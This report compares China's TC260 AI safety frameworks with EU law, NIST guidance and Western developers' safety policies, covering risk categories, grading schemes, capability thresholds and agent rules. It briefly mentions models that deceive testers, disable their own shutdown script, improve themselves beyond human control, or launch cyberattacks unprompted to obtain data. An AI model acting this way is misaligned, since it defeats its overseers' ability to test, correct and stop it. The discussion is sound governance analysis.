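| Google DeepMind, third version | People in high-stakes situations | Someone who misuses the model | Not specified |

TC260's framework covers states that use AI to manipulate other countries, but not governments that use it to shape their own citizens' beliefs. The duty to uphold core socialist values makes some of that shaping compulsory. The phrase about automated accounts "gaining discourse power" implies that someone else should hold that power. In China, that is largely the party-state, whose internet regulator guides TC260's work on AI.

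European law also restricts governments to some extent. A ministry that deployed a manipulative chatbot to get people off welfare could break the Act's ban, because the definition of a deployer includes public authorities. But the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover an army's influence campaign abroad. Developers address state campaigns in their terms of use and publish reports on them. OpenAI's first such report, in May 2024, described covert operations from Russia, China and Iran, and one by a commercial company in Israel.

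In September 2025, Flynn and colleagues presented Google DeepMind's category, which covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Like the Chinese entry, it emphasises deliberate misuse. A chatbot that slowly makes people dependent because its maker earns more from long conversations fits neither description well.

European researchers have studied that case. Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* is part of a report on "cognitive integrity", which the think tank defines as "the capacity to think, decide and act autonomously". It examines business incentives, data practices and product design as possible sources of influence. TC260 considers similar mechanisms in its entries on cocoons and emotional dependence, so the two sides are closer on commercial influence over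 users than on political influence over citizens.

### Work and the intelligence divide

TC260 has gone further on employment than Western developers have in their safety policies. In a clause that Sheehan and Singer quote, Framework 2.0 states that AI diminishes "the value of labor as a production factor". This means a firm that once needed more workers to produce more can now add computing power instead.

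The International AI Safety Report also includes job losses from AI among its systemic risks, but NIST's profile does not list them separately. The AI Act regulates AI that ranks job applicants or decides on promotion and dismissal, but it does not regulate AI for replacing workers. Under the Code, a provider could examine mass unemployment as a risk to society as a whole, but would have to show that it is linked to the most advanced capabilities. Among developers, Anthropic publishes an index of how people in different occupations use its models, but its safety policy does not require any action based on the results.

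In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 presented changes in employment as a threat to the "traditional social order". The international report treats job loss mainly as a harm to workers. A government worried about order might press large employers to delay layoffs, while one worried about workers' incomes might let the layoffs proceed and pay for retraining. TC260's later wording about falling demand for labour describes the economic problem itself, which brings the two texts closer.

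TC260 gives the intelligence divide only one sentence in the first framework, saying that it could widen between regions. Others outside China share this concern. The 2025 International AI Safety Report listed a global divide in AI research and development among its systemic risks, and in July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese-sponsored resolution on building AI capacity in poorer countries.

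The divide in access to AI does not fit a developer's capability thresholds, because those measure what a model can do. Some safeguards make the divide worse. Limiting a model that is very good at hacking to a few trusted customers reduces misuse, but a hospital in a country with no such customers may have to defend itself against cyberattacks with weaker tools.

### Foreign export controls as an AI risk

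The supply-chain clause has grown slightly since 2024. In version 1.0, TC260 warned that certain countries could use technology barriers and export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. In version 3.0, TC260 adds "services" to this list. Services matter because a company can withdraw them at once. OpenAI, for example, began blocking access from China to its programming interface in July 2024.

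In the first version, TC260's countermeasure was to tell developers to consider the security of their supply chain and to track and repair flaws in hardware and software. These steps help with faulty chips but do little when chips are never delivered.

Western governments also worry about AI supply chains, but mostly about different failures. NIST's entry on third-party components covers parts of uncertain origin or quality. A January 2025 US rule restricts Chinese hardware and software in connected cars, for fear that a supplier could spy on drivers or take over vehicles. The EU's Chips Act is closer to the Chinese concern because it sets up monitoring and emergency measures for semiconductor shortages. None of these texts classifies another country's export policy as a flaw in AI.

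Beijing has since drafted export controls of its own. On 16 October 2026, a month after Framework 3.0, the Ministry of Commerce published 40 proposed additions to China's catalogue of controlled technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, and most of the proposed rules concern AI. The draft was open for comment for a month, but companies had to register exports of all the listed technologies immediately. ChinaTalk says that in recent years the catalogue has mainly listed technologies in which China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries.

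TC260's complaint about "unilateral coercive measures" is therefore hard to read as a general principle. A Chinese official could defend the new controls on national security grounds, just as American officials defend their chip restrictions, and the framework has no test for distinguishing legitimate controls from coercive ones. In 2024, it already included an instruction for Chinese developers to comply with export controls when they provided models abroad.

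In September 2026, the state-owned newspaper Global Times made a better safety argument for the clause. According to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, it said that shutting China out of global AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control". Developers who cannot learn from one another's failures may well repeat them. However, this is an argument for sharing safety research and incident reports. A shortage of chips might also slow the training of dangerous models, so export controls do not necessarily all make AI less safe.

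### Sovereignty and trustworthy AI

The opening principles of Framework 1.0 included a commitment to safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests". Version 3.0 omits that phrase from its opening principles, but according to OhmyNews, its appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. That right presumably concerns countries under pressure to choose between American and Chinese technology.

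The EU's best-known list, the 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, has seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and transparency. A developer can work towards all of them in a particular system. Sovereignty can also be partly technical, for instance when a customer wants its data kept in the country, but no design feature stops one government from putting pressure on another. European politicians often discuss technological sovereignty too, but usually in connection with industrial policy rather than as a property of trustworthy AI.

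Framework 2.0 and the EU both use the term "trustworthy AI", but the framework includes some things under it that the EU would not recognise. This complicates the legal scholar Hong Yanqing's claim, made to China Daily, that Framework 2.0 brought China further into line with international norms by responding to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI". The appendix does put human control first, as many European texts would.

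### Fundamental rights and prohibited uses

The largest gap on the Chinese side is fundamental rights. The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter, including democracy and the rule of law. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory described the aims of Framework 2.0 as national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

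The Chinese framework does cover risks to individuals. Its first principle in 2024 was to act against risks to national security, the public interest and individuals' legitimate rights, in that order. TC260 now lists the public's legitimate rights first, followed by the public interest, national security and human survival. This is weak evidence of a change in priorities, because the new order may just run from the smallest scale to the largest.

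The more important difference is whom people can assert those rights against. "Legitimate rights and interests" are those that the law grants. European fundamental rights also limit the law itself. In 2014, for example, the EU's highest court struck down a directive on storing communications data because it violated them. China's constitution has a chapter on fundamental rights, but Chinese courts cannot annul a statute that conflicts with it. A Chinese user may therefore have a good claim against a company that misuses her data but no comparable way to challenge a law that requires the company to censor her.

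The lists of prohibited grounds for discrimination also differ. In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 named ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health, "among others". The EU Charter also lists political opinion and sexual orientation, but not region or occupation. Both lists are open-ended, so an omission does not make discrimination on that ground acceptable.

TC260's framework also has no equivalent of the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Apart from manipulation, the Act bans:

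- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a personality profile alone
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- reading emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person

The two sides describe nearly the same harm from social scoring but respond to it differently. The EU's AI Act prohibits rating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the context the data came from. TC260 warned in 2024 against using AI to analyse people's behaviour, status and personality and sort them into groups for discriminatory treatment. Both descriptions would cover a landlord who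 rejected a tenant because an algorithm gave her a low score based on her social media posts. Instead of a prohibition, TC260 lists the harm among its ethical risks and recommends filtering the training data and checking the outputs, though filtering would do little to stop a landlord who wants to discriminate.

Chinese law covers some of what the framework leaves out. Rules in force since June 2025 stop companies from making facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity when another method would work, and forbid facial recognition cameras in places like hotel rooms and public toilets. But the rules do not ban police from using live facial recognition in the street.

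These categories are European rather than generally Western. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not treat fundamental rights or social scoring as frontier risks, although OpenAI bans social scoring in its terms of use. On this subject the EU differs from these companies almost as much as it does from TC260.

### Studies that count the overlap

Two systematic comparisons address the question more broadly, but both predate the current framework. In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) analysed eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 company policies. They extracted 314 risk categories and arranged them in four tiers. The top tier consists of system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks.

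The study appeared in June 2024, before Framework 1.0. Its Chinese sources were binding rules and related documents on subjects such as recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services, and they concentrate on content and users' rights. The study is therefore a good guide to what Chinese regulators already required, but not to what they have since said about models that deceive testers. The figure of 314 also depends on how finely the researchers divided each subject, since one sentence on hate speech could add several categories while a page on loss of control added only one.

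Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground between the United States and China in more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries. They read the documents in the original languages and coded them with an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI governance texts. Their paper, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, reports moderate to strong overlap on several points, including concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems.

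Reading the originals avoids many of the translation problems that affect the Chinese framework, but the coding uses broad labels, which make agreement easier to find. An American entry on faulty medical software and a Chinese entry on faulty censorship software could both count as "reliability". AGORA's archive tags Framework 1.0 with ten risk factors, while TC260 lists 26 risks.

This study appeared in 2025, when only version 1.0 was available. TC260 has since added material on open-weight models, agents and rule-breaking models, so a repeat of the study would probably find more overlap on frontier risks. It would probably not find more overlap on illegal content, export controls or sovereignty, since TC260 has kept those subjects.

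### Do the two sides fear the same things?

Brian Tse's view is that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. This fits the technical entries well, and Tse has direct knowledge because his organisation, Concordia AI, works in both Chinese and English. But he was speaking about experts, who do not decide what a government counts as a threat.

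OhmyNews argues the opposite, that the two governments use the same word for safeguards but enter negotiations with different definitions of the threat. It bases this on comparing Framework 3.0 with measures under discussion in the US Congress, such as audits of developers and a ban on superintelligence. This exaggerates the contrast because it sets a broad Chinese list against narrow American proposals. If the comparison used NIST's profile instead of the bills, disinformation and harmful content would appear on both sides. The argument is stronger for ideological security and export controls, which remain distinctive whichever Western text one chooses.

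Chinese state media have given OhmyNews some support. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of the most advanced models in September 2026, China Daily described the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA. The editorial appeared on 14 September, the day TC260 published a framework that warns of AI improving itself beyond human control. The two positions do not necessarily conflict, because one can believe a danger is real and still suspect a competitor's reasons for raising it, as many American critics of the companies do.

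Both views can be right about different risks. Tse's description fits a model that disables its own shutdown script, because engineers in Beijing and San Francisco would have the same problem. When the harm is to a political order, the two governments disagree about what counts as harm, and agreeing on priorities would not resolve that disagreement.

Disinformation would be a useful test, because it falls between the two. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open government talks on AI, and in June CISS published a collection of essays, including one on possible cooperation against AI-generated falsehoods. Officials could probably agree to act on a fake video that starts a bank run, but they would find it much harder to agree on an accurate video of a protest that one of the governments calls a rumour.

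## What a category triggers: grades, thresholds and binding rules

After a risk is named, someone must still decide how serious a particular case is and what action to require. In China, risks are graded largely by how people use a system. Western developers use capability thresholds, and the EU has a regulator that can impose fines.

### How Chinese risk grading works

In Framework 1.0, TC260 proposed sorting AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and registering those whose computing and reasoning capacity reached "a certain threshold". This resembles a Western capability threshold, but TC260 gave no number. SESEC notes that the first version had only the concept of grading systems, and that TC260 introduced risk grading in 2.0.

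Framework 2.0 assigns a risk one of five grades, from low to extremely serious, based on the application, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The grade determines how strict the safety measures should be.

In version 3.0, TC260 still has risks graded first and measures then matched to the grade. The Chinese sentence ends its list of factors with *deng* (等), "and so on", so a regulator could add another, such as whether the damage is reversible. Legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that safety requirements should rise and fall with the risk that innovation brings. A grade can therefore reduce a company's work as well as add to it, which suits a framework that puts innovation first.

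The first appendix of 3.0 sets out the grading principles in about three pages of Chinese, a third of the length of the agent appendix. The five grades are not new, although OhmyNews lists them as a new feature, along with a system of detailed rules for each industry. Sheehan and Singer found that 2.0 had already called on sector regulators to adapt the scheme. 3.0 seems to change mainly the emphasis. CCTV News reports that it puts more weight on grading, on measures that match the grade, and on practicality.

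Sheehan and Singer called the 2025 scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Two hospitals applying general principles to the same product could easily grade it differently, so consistent grading depends heavily on the standard TC260 is writing to accompany those principles.

### The draft grading standard

Ten days after it released Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard. On 15 July 2026 it published a draft for comment. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes a two-stage procedure that developers and operators of AI applications would carry out themselves.

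The first stage identifies the types of risk from three aspects of the application:

- the setting, such as finance, healthcare or education
- the task, such as generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously
- the system's capability and autonomy

In the second stage, the company estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. The result is one of five levels, and if more than one applies, the strictest counts. For example, if a hospital chatbot had a low risk of giving offensive answers and a major risk of giving wrong advice on medicines, the whole application would presumably be rated major.

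The draft replaces scale, one of the framework's three factors, with the task. This is useful because the same model in the same hospital might write appointment letters or adjust a ventilator. Scale may still count indirectly, since a failure that affects more people is more severe.

Estimating likelihood is harder. An insurer can work out the chance of a car crash from millions of past journeys, but nobody has comparable records of AI agents attacking banks. A company that grades its own product also has a reason to assume the worst outcome is unlikely. The estimate therefore needs outside checks, which Li Yangchun described in the CCTV report as part of the plan for 3.0.

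The top four levels, from "general" to "extraordinarily major", have the same names as the four levels of emergency in China's Emergency Response Law. Officials who have dealt with floods and industrial accidents will know these terms, although here they describe risks that may never materialize.

An appendix to the draft lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. This list is closer to the application groups in Framework 1.0 than to those in Framework 3.0, which came out two months after the draft and gives agents and robots their own groups. TC260 will probably have to reconcile the draft's list with the one in 3.0 before it finishes the standard.

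China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and says the long consultation suggests that TC260 expects substantial input. The year is probably an error, because 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft appeared, a normal consultation period for a Chinese national standard. If the deadline was in 2026, the consultation closed the day before Framework 3.0 came out.

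In June 2026 Xinhuanet and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, published a guide that sets out five levels for assistant agents, L1 to L5. According to Xinhua, the levels measure how well protected an agent is, with the strongest defences at L5. This is almost the opposite of TC260's scale, where the fifth grade is for applications that carry the greatest risk. The guide also recommends building agents on an authoritative knowledge base. Xinhuanet promotes one of its own, so it has a commercial interest in the advice.

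The industry ministry is also building a safety benchmark, which will cover 31 risks in five categories, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services also list 31 risks in five categories, so the ministry's research centre has probably reused that list. The centre said that existing frameworks do not meet complex governance needs and that industry needs a standard testing platform. For now, a Chinese company could get several different scores for one product.

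### How a capability threshold works

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes what a developer's policy usually contains: how the company analyses paths to catastrophe, how it gathers evidence about a model's capabilities, which safeguards are adequate at each level, and how it ensures it follows its own rules. Thresholds determine which safeguards apply, given the evidence about a model's capabilities.

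OpenAI staff first run automated tests, such as a set of hacking problems, as a proxy for a dangerous ability. If the results are worrying, they follow up with slower and more expensive work, such as tests by outside experts. An internal safety advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

A model at OpenAI's High level needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, because staff or thieves could misuse it, or it could cause harm itself, before any customer has access. The safeguards include refusals, user monitoring and stronger protection of the weights.

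Tests are imprecise, so a sensible company acts before a model reaches the dangerous level. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a safety margin to allow for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail, according to the comparison in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). For example, a developer that believes real danger starts when a model solves 60% of a set of problems might strengthen its safeguards at 45%. METR (2025) built this kind of decision into its sample policy, which it revised in November 2025 to take account of the Code and Californian law. Under the revised policy, the developer follows a structured process, comparing its results with risk tiers before deciding whether to proceed.

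The company itself makes the decision, which is the weak point. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still relies on capability levels, though it now combines misalignment and automated AI research in one risk domain. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes a stricter security standard but finds the new governance section thin. It concludes that the policy depends on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

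An AI developer chooses the threshold, designs the test, interprets the result and earns money if the model passes. Other dangerous industries do not usually work this way. In aviation and nuclear power, for example, a regulator approves the aircraft or the reactor. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 company policies against 65 criteria adapted from such fields.

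### The EU's presumption and its powers

The AI Act uses the amount of computation used to train a model as a first filter because it is much easier to measure than capability. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite meeting the threshold, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because of its test results or number of users.

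The provider then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

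These powers apply to the Act rather than to the voluntary Code. A provider that has not signed the Code still has the legal duties and must show that it meets them some other way. Neither developers' thresholds nor China's risk grades give an outside body comparable power over a model itself. The compute figure mainly determines which providers have to examine their models. It is a poor measure of danger, because a model trained wastefully on poor data could exceed it and still be mediocre.

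### One model in an office and in a power grid

Suppose a developer completes a model that can find and exploit software flaws as well as a human expert. A firm of eight people uses it in a tool that tidies spreadsheets. Later, an electricity company connects the same model to the software that controls a province's power grid.

Under the Chinese method, the office tool and the grid system have the same level of intelligence but very different applications and scales. The office tool would probably get a low or moderate grade, and the grid system one of the two highest. The law-firm guide *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）* (On AI agent risk prevention and compliance, part two), published on the legal site Mondaq, makes a similar distinction in a four-level scheme for companies, with polishing text at the lowest level and changes to production systems at the highest. High-risk actions would need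 advance approval, a second reviewer or a person to carry them out.

OpenAI would assess the model before either customer received it. If the model reached the High level, it would need the same basic safeguards in the office as in the control room.

| | Office tool | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese risk grade | Probably low or moderate | Probably major or extremely serious |
| Developer's threshold | Reached | Reached |
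| Developer's safeguards | Refusals, monitoring, protected weights | The same |
| EU duties for the model | Apply if it counts as a systemic-risk model | The same |
| EU tier for the use | None | High-risk if the software is a safety component |

The Chinese grade could miss the danger of a spreadsheet tool at an eight-person firm. If the tool has internet access, an employee could ask it to break into a competitor's network, or the agent could start an attack itself to obtain missing data. The damage would depend on what the model can reach and very little on the firm's size. The draft standard could correct this, because the company must consider severity and the strictest level counts, but only if someone at the firm considers cyberattacks when grading the tool.

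Scale is also hard to measure. If ten thousand small firms buy the same tool, each might record a small deployment, even though one flaw would affect them all. The tool's supplier can see the total, so the grade should account for the supplier's figures.

A developer's threshold could miss the danger in the grid. If the electricity company chose a weaker, cheaper model that is below every threshold, that model could still misread a sensor and cut off power to a hospital, even with no hacking ability. If the company used the expert model instead, safeguards that make it refuse to write malware would not prevent a bad decision about electricity supply. The developer also may not know how much authority the operator has given the model.

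European law makes the model's provider responsible for addressing systemic risk, and gives the provider and operator of the grid software the high-risk duties once those apply. The law still leaves a gap when a small office uses a capable model, because that use has no special tier and protection depends entirely on the model provider's safeguards.

### How Chinese categories become rules

TC260 published a draft AI Safety Standards System in January 2025. Sheehan and Singer describe it as a map of the current and future technical standards needed to put Framework 1.0 into practice. A standard's legal force depends on its type. Chinese law forbids selling products or providing services that do not meet a mandatory national standard (GB). A recommended standard (GB/T) is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and a guidance document (GB/Z) is weaker still.

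The labelling of AI-generated content is the clearest case of a risk category leading to a binding rule. In Framework 1.0, TC260 lists the risk that people cannot tell what is real and, as a governance measure, calls for standards on visible and hidden labels. A mandatory standard and a regulation on labelling took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must now visibly label synthetic text, images, sound and video, and add information about the source to the file's metadata.

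The CAC published the draft labelling regulation on 14 September 2024, five days after Framework 1.0, so officials must have been working on both at the same time. The framework alone therefore does not explain the regulation. It can describe work already under way as well as start new work, so it did not necessarily cause every rule that followed it.

Rules for agents have developed in the opposite order, starting with a government policy that the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued on 8 May 2026. According to the Reuters report in The Standard, the policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Under the policy, users should learn about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say.

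Reuters calls these provisions rules. The first part of the law-firm guide, *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, more accurately calls the text a policy document that shows where regulation is heading. The policy has its own scheme for classifying and grading agents. It divides their risks into inherent risks, supply-chain risks and risks derived from applications, which is close to the framework's structure but not identical.

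China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters would be the world's first. Once in force, the standard could keep an unsafe agent off the Chinese market, which neither the May policy nor Framework 3.0 can do on its own.

| Date | Document | Force |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Guidance |
| January 2025 | Draft AI Safety Standards System | Plan for later standards |
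| September 2025 | Content-labelling standard and regulation | Mandatory |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Guidance |
| January 2026 | TC260 guide to security principles for AI applications | Guidance |
| May 2026 | Policy on agents | Government policy |
| July 2026 | Draft grading standard | Not yet in force |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Guidance |
| Still in drafting | Agent safety standard | Mandatory once adopted |

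OhmyNews describes a chain from the framework to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and then to grading within companies. This describes the plan well, but much of the plan is unfinished. In July 2026 TC260 was still looking for participants to write guides for finance, healthcare and broadcasting. OhmyNews also mentions a standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, whose prefix shows that it is only guidance.

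The main legal requirement for a Chinese chatbot applies regardless of its risk grade. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and register its service if the service is offered to the public and could influence public opinion. China Briefing reports that more than 700 models had been registered by the end of 2025. The office tool in the example would not need to be registered if the firm used it only internally, however good the model was at hacking.

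The CAC can also delay products without a formal threshold. Outlook India reports that Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the regulator finished the generative AI rules, and that several major products came out after the rules took effect that August. The delay affected public releases but did not stop laboratories from training more capable models. Beijing has not adopted a general slowdown, and since early 2026 it has pushed for AI in every industry.

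### Anthropic's pledge to pause

While several Chinese documents are becoming binding, Anthropic has loosened the most demanding promise in its safety policy. Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

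A serious argument for the change is that if the more careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the most capable models will come from developers with weaker safeguards, and the pause may not make the world safer. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports, which could at least inform governments and competitors.

The drawback is that the threshold now triggers less. Leading developers are usually close to one another, so a promise to pause only with a significant lead may seldom apply. Anthropic would also judge the size of its own lead. OpenAI has had a similar exception since 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

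The pattern of Chinese rules getting stricter and Western ones getting weaker has exceptions on both sides. The Chinese rules that have become mandatory cover labels and public services, and none requires a company to stop training a dangerous model. In the West, legislators have begun to turn company policies into legal duties. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish and explain the change.

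### Thresholds from Shanghai

The risk framework that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 shows that capability thresholds are not only a Western idea. It defines two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that the developer should not accept. The lines divide models into three zones:

- green, where the developer can release the model and keep monitoring it
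- yellow, where it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release
- red, where it should suspend development, deployment or both

The red zone requires something like the pause that Anthropic no longer promises, whether or not the laboratory is ahead of its competitors. But the framework is voluntary, and the laboratory has not yet had to suspend a leading commercial model under it.

The method also combines features of the two approaches in the worked example. It covers where people use the model, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. The developer would therefore assess an expert hacking model differently in an office with no network access than in a grid control room, but would have to examine its hacking ability in both cases.

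The laboratory used the method in a technical report the same month. None of the models it tested crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most were also in it for biological and chemical risks. An update in early 2026 added harder cyberattack scenarios and tests of whether agents become less safe as they extend their own memory and tools.

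Those reassuring results on cyberattacks are now old. Concordia AI also monitors 47 frontier models from around the world. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the group warned that such models could find software flaws on their own and might launch attacks. The group also pointed to signs of AI improving itself and to less time for people to review new systems. The two studies used different methods, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the change, but threshold results need regular updating.

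The Shanghai framework is much closer to OpenAI's policy than to TC260's grading scheme. Its influence is harder to judge, because the laboratory is a respected state-backed institute but companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot develop China's most widely used models. The framework would have far more influence if TC260 adopted its red lines in the grading standard or the agent safety standard.

### Domestic regulators or foreign governments?

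How much readers should trust the Chinese categories depends partly on whether TC260 is writing for its own regulators or for foreign governments. TC260 has always claimed an international purpose. It drew up Framework 1.0 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, and to build consensus among governments, international organisations and companies. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) also describes the first version as closely tied to that initiative. In its statement on 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, the CAC hopes for cross-border governance and cooperation under multilateral mechanisms. Hong Yanqing told China Daily that China was offering its own "solution" for global AI governance.

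In 3.0, TC260 adds a specific diplomatic goal, asking countries in its principle on cooperation to use the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. The timing also helped Beijing, because a new safety framework makes it easier to argue that China belongs in any global one. A China Daily editorial made that argument the same day while opposing the American call for a slowdown. According to CNA, it said that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

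The evidence for a domestic purpose comes more from how people have used the text. TC260 asked for help with a grading standard within days of publishing 2.0, and a draft now exists. The law-firm guide to agents takes part of its definition from Framework 2.0, so lawyers already use the document to advise companies. The agent appendix in 3.0 also gives instructions that would be of little use to a foreign ministry, on how to withdraw an agent's credentials and clean up leftover processes when the agent is retired.

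Sheehan and Singer, who favour the domestic reading, add that China addressed diplomats separately in 2025, through an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" that it presented at the UN that September. They see the framework as a way to lead by example abroad, but not as preparation for a particular international agreement.

Another small hint is that Xinhua's notice on 3.0 links the first two versions to the Global AI Governance Initiative but attributes the third to new trends in AI and new problems in governing it. The difference could just be in the wording, since the principles of 3.0 still call for a global framework.

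The framework is better read as a document for a domestic audience, especially its risk categories, grading scheme and guidance on agents, because Chinese regulators and companies have a practical use for them. The principles serve both domestic and foreign audiences, and the passages on shared benefits and global consensus need a more cautious reading. Foreign ministry spokespeople can quote the framework abroad even if most of it is meant for Chinese officials and engineers.
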